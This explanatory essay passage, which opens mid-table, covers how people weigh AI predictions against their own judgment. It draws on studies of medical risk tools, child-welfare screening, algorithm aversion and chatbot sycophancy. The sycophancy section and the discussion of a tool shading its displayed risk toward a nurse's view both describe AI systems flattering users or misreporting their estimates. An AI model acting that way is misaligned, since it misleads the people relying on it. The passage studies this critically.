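| Total right | 850 | 850 |
| Model right when they disagree | 120 of 190 (63%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |

The second model can correct only half as many of the doctor's mistakes. If she could always tell which of them was right, she would get 920 patients right with the first model and 860 with the second. But she can't, and the second model's disagreements are more often worth acting on, so a doctor with little time to investigate might do better with it.

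These numbers are invented. Wang, Vallon, Pazzani and their colleagues compared their models' accuracy over all patients, and that comparison cannot show whether training a model to match experts has this effect. To find out, researchers would need to record the experts' own predictions and count how many of the wrong ones each model corrects.

### Constraining conclusions

All of these methods constrain a model's reasoning, but its predictions can still contradict the user's judgment. A tool whose predicted risk can't fall as a patient's breathing speeds up can still predict that a patient who looks well to a nurse is about to deteriorate. Constraining the model's conclusions would instead move its predictions towards what the user already thinks. If a tool estimates a risk of 80% but displays 50% because the nurse thinks the risk is 20%, the prediction will seem more plausible to her but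 be less useful.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005 working paper, published in a journal in 2006) shows why a source might do this even if its audience wants only the truth. In their model, some newspapers are excellent and always report the truth. Others are ordinary. Their information is usually right, and they can choose what to print. Readers can't tell the two kinds apart, and every newspaper wants readers to think it is excellent.

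Suppose readers think each of 100 new policies has a 70% chance of working, and they are right on average. An excellent paper would report that 70 work and 30 fail. An ordinary paper whose information is 80% accurate would, if it reported that information honestly, say that 62 work and 38 fail. A report of failure would therefore make readers suspect that the paper is ordinary.

The ordinary paper can avoid this by changing about 8 of its 38 reports of failure into reports of success. It would then report success 70 times, like an excellent paper, and readers could no longer tell the two apart by what they print. It has no reason to change more, because reports of failure would then become a sign of an excellent paper. Its overall accuracy would fall only from 80% to 78%, but it would correctly report 19 of the 30 failures instead of 24, and most of the loss would be in reports that would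 have corrected its readers.

In general, if θ is the probability that readers give to the more likely answer and π is the accuracy of the ordinary paper's information, the share of unwelcome findings it changes is:

(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π)

This share rises as readers become more certain of the answer and falls as the paper's information improves. The formula applies when 0.5 ≤ θ < π and readers never learn the truth.

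Outside evidence reduces the slant. If readers are likely enough to find out what really happened, the paper reports honestly because a false report is too risky. Competing papers can have the same effect by exposing each other's errors, but not if one company owns them all. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that local sports columnists do not excessively favour the home team in their forecasts, which the next match will test. They also found that television news treated the two main candidates in the 2000 American election more equally in more competitive markets. This fits their theory, although other differences between markets could also explain it.

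A hospital could create the same incentive by choosing the tool its nurses find most accurate. Like the loan officer who judged models by how often they agreed with her, the hospital would reward developers whose tools rarely contradict the user. The risk should be lower for predictions that staff can check within days, and higher in child protection or lending, where they may never learn the outcome.

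### Chatbots that seek approval

A risk score usually gives the same answer whoever reads it, but a chatbot can adjust its answer to each user. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings or their choices between two responses. If people prefer responses that agree with them, this training can produce sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

Several experiments have found that people prefer sycophantic AI. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic AI's responses about 9% higher in quality than those of a less agreeable version, and trusted it 6% to 9% more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When they chose which one to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic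 one, well above the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper readers want only accuracy and mistake agreement for it, but many of the AI users seem to have enjoyed the agreement itself. Telling them how accurate each AI was might therefore not have changed their choice.

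Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared people's ratings of a chatbot with how well it kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly disputed them. The model, GPT-5.4-mini, was 81.9% accurate when the researchers told it to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when they told it to agree as much as possible.

They then had 200 people discuss policies with one of these versions or a mildly sycophantic one, and 198 others get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the one with no special instructions. Yet the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. Participants had little chance to notice which version was more accurate in these tasks, so the result may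 not hold where mistakes are obvious. They may also have disliked the most accurate version's manner, since it was instructed to point out problems in their reasoning.

Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in these ratings between the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between responses and found that the preferred response was only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences were often in cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Training on such choices may therefore encourage flattery only in some situations.

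The best evidence that chatbots don't push people's decisions further apart, even when they favor each person's initial leaning, comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people tasks such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. People who had leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to push them further apart.

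When the economists made the chatbot more sycophantic, it didn't bring people as close together, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. Suppose a nurse estimates a risk at 20% and knows that her tool always displays the midpoint between its estimate and hers. If it displays 50%, she can work out that its estimate is 80%. She goes wrong only if the tool flatters her more than she expects.

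She can't do this if the tool leaves out the unwelcome finding altogether. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot still gave some arguments against the user's view, and when these made up a larger share of its arguments, people with opposite leanings ended up with more similar views.

### Approval of reasons

Vallon and colleagues have considered training medical risk models on clinicians' preferences, much as developers train chatbots. As a first step, they showed six clinicians pairs of charts for 216 patients. One chart in each pair came from the constrained model and the other from the unconstrained model, and each showed the five factors that most affected that model's prediction of survival. The clinicians chose the chart that seemed to reflect the better prediction. The more the two models' explanations differed, the clearer the difference was to the clinicians. The next step would be to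 reward a model for producing the kind of chart clinicians choose.

Training a model on clinicians' choices between charts could constrain its conclusions rather than its reasons. When the researchers surveyed clinicians about the nine factors, the clinicians gave general rules that other experts can check, such as that survival should not improve with tumour stage. But a clinician who compares charts for one patient can see which factors raise or lower his predicted survival, and may choose the chart that fits her own view of how he will do. If she is wrong, training on her choice rewards the model for sharing her mistake. The researchers' records show whether each patient was alive ten years later, so before using clinicians' choices for training, they could check how often clinicians prefer the chart from the less accurate prediction.

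## How can a tool be built around what experts need to know?

Training a model on what experts know may make its reasons easier to believe, but the model can still predict an outcome they aren't asking about. Developers need to first choose which outcome to predict, because a better display or a more accurate model cannot make up for predicting the wrong one.

### Immediate danger and later removal

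For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny County hotline. The staff mainly wanted to know whether a child was safe now, but the county's score ranks the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

One supervisor gave the example of a 15- or 16-year-old who has been skipping school. His family's records can produce a high score, although truancy does not put a teenager in danger. The supervisor can be right that he is safe tonight even if the score correctly indicates that children with similar records often end up in care.

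Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reported children are in immediate danger, that the authorities will remove 150 within two years, and that 60 children belong to both groups. A perfect judgment of immediate danger and a perfect forecast of removal would differ on 130 children. Of these, 90 are safe now but will be removed later, and 40 are in danger now but will stay at home. A call screener who judged the forecast by immediate danger would think it was wrong about 90 of the 150 children it flagged, and improving its accuracy could not change her mind because it already predicts removal perfectly.

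Kawakami and colleagues warn that researchers who compare workers' accuracy with the tool's may be judging the workers on a task they are not doing.

The county chose the two-year outcome to make staff consider long-term risk as well. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the county intended the score to help when a call leaves the risk unclear. Some of the workers whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed liked this idea but did not know how much weight to give the score. Others objected in principle to using a long-term forecast to decide whether to investigate today. Their dispute with the county is about policy, so data on the tool's accuracy cannot settle it.

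One worker raised another problem with using removal as the target. Only the agency can remove a child, so its involvement with a family makes removal more likely. A high score may therefore partly predict what the agency will do.

The county could have the tool predict harm in the next few days instead, if its records show which children were in danger at the time of the call. Otherwise, the county could display the two-year target next to the score and decide how to respond to a high long-term risk, perhaps by offering the family help instead of investigating.

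### The cost of a missed case

A nurse and a tool can agree on the outcome and its probability and still seem to disagree. Suppose the nurse thinks that missing a deteriorating patient is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm. If the patient's risk is p, doing nothing has an average cost of 10p, and calling the doctor has an average cost of 1 − p. She should call when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means when the risk is above 1/11, or about 9%. In general:

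threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

A tool that flags patients at a predicted risk of 50% treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. It doesn't flag a patient with a 20% risk, so it seems wrong to a nurse who is rightly worried about him, even if it also estimates his risk at 20%.

The table compares the two thresholds for 1,000 patients. The tool correctly gives 800 of them a risk of 2%, 150 a risk of 20% and 50 a risk of 70%.

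| | Flags at 50% | Flags at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 50 | 200 |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 46 | 16 |
| False alarms | 15 | 135 |
| Correct predictions | 93.9% | 84.9% |
| Total cost (missed case = 10, false alarm = 1) | 475 | 295 |

The lower threshold makes the tool less accurate but more useful to this nurse. It also makes two thirds of the alarms false, which could destroy her trust if she expects an alarm to mean the patient will probably deteriorate. Showing the probability would help, because a 20% risk is consistent with thinking the patient will probably be fine but wanting someone to check.

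Hospitals also need to check the threshold after they install a tool. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system needed a new threshold when it moved from old images to live use at 12 British sites, because the new data differed from the old.

### Showing the tool's track record

Lu and Yin found that when people know how accurate a model is, they rely less on whether it agrees with them to judge its accuracy. A tool could show its record of accuracy next to the user's own.

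In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) tested such a display on people running an imaginary bread shop. The analysis covered 609 participants, who decided each day how many loaves to order without knowing demand. For 30 of the days, most of them saw an AI's suggestion after making their own choice and could switch to it. One group also saw the AI's total profit so far beside their own.

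This group ended up trusting AI more than people who saw only the suggestions (4.84 out of 7, compared with 4.09). But they adopted the suggestions only slightly more often (48.2%, compared with 45.2%), and this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers do not report profits separately for the two groups, so we cannot tell whether the display improved decisions. Participants would have earned about 10% more on average if they had always followed the AI, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

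Even the effect on trust is uncertain, because the researchers recruited the group with the profit display four months after the others, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The gap in trust did remain after the researchers adjusted for people's initial trust in AI.

Altintas and colleagues suspect that participants judged the AI by how close its suggestions came to each day's demand. But the AI was designed to maximise profit over many days, and the most profitable order can differ from the best guess at tomorrow's sales. If running out of bread costs more than throwing some away, a good manager orders more than she expects to sell and usually has loaves left over. Participants may have counted those loaves as the AI's errors. Dietvorst and colleagues had already found that seeing a model's errors makes people reluctant to use it, even when it outperforms a human.

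A more useful display might show whether the user or the tool was right when they disagreed. Separate results for each do not show this. If a nurse's screen showed that the tool had been right in 19 of their last 23 disagreements, she would know she should usually change her mind when they disagree.

### Letting users adjust a forecast

The evidence is better for letting users alter a tool's forecast. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted how 20 school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. They knew that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most had to choose in advance between using the model for all 20 students and using only their own forecasts.

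When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose a model they could not adjust, 71% chose one they could adjust by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% chose one they could adjust by up to 2. People seemed to want some control, but the amount made little difference to them.

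In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts on average than people who could not, because more of them used it. The design therefore improved decisions as well as acceptance. Their adjustments do not seem to have contributed, though. In a third experiment, 818 people made a first round of forecasts and then chose a method for the second. These were their average errors in the second round:

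| Method chosen | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |
| Model, with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.9 |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. People chose their own methods, so the rows may also compare different kinds of people. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or unlimited adjustments, and those offered limited adjustments made smaller errors.

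Being able to adjust the model also seems to have made people more willing to use it unchanged. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust it chose the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts. Part of the difference may be because the second group had made no forecasts in the first round, so they had not seen how large their own errors would be.

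Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to accept forecasts they could change slightly, whether the forecasts came from a person or an algorithm. Letting people make small changes raised the share who accepted another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who accepted an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* confirms that people become more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its results by even a few per cent. Letting them influence the algorithm's design had much less effect. Developers who consult experts while building a model may improve it, but they should not assume the experts will then accept its predictions.

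Limiting adjustments would be harmful when the user knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. If a nurse sees that a loose sensor set off an alarm, she needs to discard the prediction, and a two-point adjustment would not help. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm doesn't. A hospital could let staff make small changes freely and require a specific reason for large ones, although these experiments did not test that.

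### Asking for a judgment first

Many tools could ask users for their own judgment before showing a prediction. This alone may not improve decisions, because the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial scored slightly higher when they saw the model's answer first.

The first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues suggests that seeing a good model's forecasts first can help people avoid very large errors. One group saw each of the model's forecasts before giving their own and could depart from it as much as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for a group that did not see the model's forecasts.

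But the forecasts of people who saw the model's first were no longer independent of it. If a nurse sees a tool's prediction and then agrees with it, her agreement adds little evidence that the prediction is right. If she gives her judgment first, her agreement is stronger evidence, and the hospital has a record of her judgment to compare with the outcome. Whether to ask her first therefore depends partly on whether the hospital wants the best decision about this patient or an independent check on the tool.

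### Presenting evidence without a verdict

A tool can also leave out its prediction and instead help the user weigh the evidence for and against each possibility. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared this design with ordinary recommendations. In their experiment, 290 people in Britain judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, such as a category shared by some of the words. Some sets included misleading words.

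One group worked alone. Three groups saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. Of these, one saw only the recommendations, one also saw an explanation, and one could also explore other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation.

The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. People without a recommendation took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. On these results alone, the evidence-first design seems to add time without a significant gain in accuracy.

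However, recommendations changed the kinds of mistakes people made. Benk and Miller measured how much evidence people needed before they said that a theme was present:

criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A lower criterion means the person accepts a theme on weaker evidence. All three kinds of recommendation lowered the criterion, by 0.19 when people saw only the recommendation and by 0.34 when they also saw an explanation.

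Suppose someone working alone accepts 50 of 100 real themes and 20 of 100 false ones. If their criterion dropped by 0.19 and they could still tell real themes from false ones equally well, they would accept about 58 real themes and 26 false ones. Their accuracy would barely change, from 65% to 66%, but more of their mistakes would be false acceptances, which would mean more false accusations if the task were identifying suspects.

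Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", but whether it is harmful depends on how bad each kind of error is. People working alone were cautious about saying that a theme was present. A nurse who is similarly cautious about calling the doctor, and who thinks a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, would benefit from a lower criterion for calling.

It is also unclear how well the evidence-first design avoids the shift. The design lowered the criterion by 0.09, which is not significantly different from zero, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of about 0.21 to a rise of about 0.03, so the true effect could be as large as that of a plain recommendation. The experiment therefore shows that recommendations can change people's standards, but not that removing them improves decisions.

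### Adding a second opinion that disagrees

A tool can keep its recommendation and add an argument against it. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, had 178 people judge whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw the same model's predictions, 12 of which were right. One group saw only the predictions, and a second also saw highlighted words that supported them. A third group saw the supporting words and then a second model's opposite prediction, with highlighted words supporting that. The fourth group saw words that the first model had highlighted for and against its own prediction.

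People who saw the second model's argument followed fewer of the first model's wrong predictions than people who saw only the supporting words or people who saw one model's evidence for both sides. An opposing prediction from another model may therefore be more persuasive than a list of counterarguments from the same model. Seeing the second model's argument also reduced people's stated trust in the AI.

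It did not make their judgments significantly more accurate, though. Reingold and colleagues treat this as a sign that people had not simply become worse at following correct predictions. But if accuracy was exactly the same, people must have rejected more of the right predictions too. With 12 right predictions and 8 wrong ones, following the right ones 10 percentage points less often would cancel out the gain from following the wrong ones 15 points less often.

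A separate group of 45 people who judged the reviews without AI was right 61% of the time. The people who saw both models agreed with the first one about as often as this group did. The dissent seems to have removed most of the AI's influence, good and bad.

The experiment was a hard test of the idea. The researchers used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, 10% of those available, and the first model was right about only 60% of these reviews, so it had little to offer. In daily use, a second opinion that appeared only when the models disagreed could tell users which predictions deserve another look. An objection manufactured for every prediction would not give them that information.

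### Reviewing disagreements once the outcome is known

All these designs leave open who was right in a particular case. If a tool records the user's initial judgment, its own prediction, the final decision and the reason for any override, staff can add the outcome later and look for patterns. Suppose nurses on a ward dismiss 100 alarms in six months and give one of two reasons:

| Reason for dismissing the alarm | Alarms dismissed | Nurse was right |
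|---|---|---|
| This blood pressure is normal for the patient | 40 | 36 |
| The patient looks well | 60 | 21 |

The developers learn that the model should account for each patient's usual blood pressure, and the nurses learn that patients who look well are often unwell. Neither group would have learned much from the total alone, which was 57 justified overrides out of 100.

Some disagreements between a person and a tool are easier to review than others. When a nurse dismisses an alarm and nobody treats the patient, the outcome shows whether she or the tool was right. But if she calls the doctor about a patient the tool has not flagged, successful treatment can prevent the decline she expected and make her look wrong. A bank could learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans only by approving some disputed applications as a test.

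Radiologists can avoid part of this problem by examining the same images again. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) describes a system that compared radiologists' reports with an AI's results on more than 111,000 CT scans. The system triggered a manual review when the AI had found a problem that the report had not, and the radiologist had never opened the AI's result. This happened 46 times, and in 26 of those cases the radiologist had missed a real finding. The reviews led to corrected reports and took fewer than two extra readings for each missed finding.

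However, this system covers only results that the radiologist had not seen. If a radiologist looked at the AI's finding and wrongly dismissed it, that would not trigger a review, even though the radiologist and the developers could learn most from that kind of disagreement.

A broader check can require far more work. *Enhancing Chest Radiograph Interpretation*, by Topff and colleagues in *European Radiology*, evaluated software that checked 25,104 chest X-rays after radiologists had completed their reports. The AI's findings differed from the report in 21.1% of cases, or about 5,300. An external radiologist reviewed these and confirmed missed findings in 0.9% of them. The hospitals' own radiologists considered about three quarters of those relevant, so the external radiologist reviewed roughly 150 cases for each relevant missed finding.

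Re-reading an image is quick, but the second reader can also be wrong, so following patients for longer is a better test. The study of Google's mammography system used 115,973 old mammograms and 39 months of follow-up, which showed the researchers which women later turned out to have cancer. The AI identified 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but was slightly worse at recognising healthy women (94.3%, compared with 95.2%). It also flagged a quarter of the cancers that were found between screening appointments. Giving these results to both groups would show radiologists what they tend to miss and developers what the AI tends to miss.

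A hospital that reviewed only disagreements would miss false confirmation, in which the user and the tool make the same mistake. It therefore also needs to check a random sample of cases in which they agreed.

Staff also have to believe that someone will use what they record. In Allegheny County, staff had to write down their reasons for overriding the highest scores, and they could send comments to the people who maintained the tool. Kawakami and colleagues found that staff rarely got a useful reply. Some said the replies mostly explained why the score was right, and several had given up commenting.

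An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the highest scores. Some workers said they sometimes followed a score against their own judgment to avoid overriding scores too often. This makes the log less useful because it records agreement when the worker disagreed.

Kawakami and colleagues recommend giving workers balanced feedback on their decisions and letting them help choose the measure of a good decision. Whether an override counts as a mistake can depend on that measure. If the supervisor closes the report on the truant teenager because he is in no immediate danger, and the authorities remove him from his home 18 months later, a review based on the outcome the tool predicts would count her decision as a mistake. To find out whether she was right about the danger, the county would have to check whether he was safe in the days after the call.
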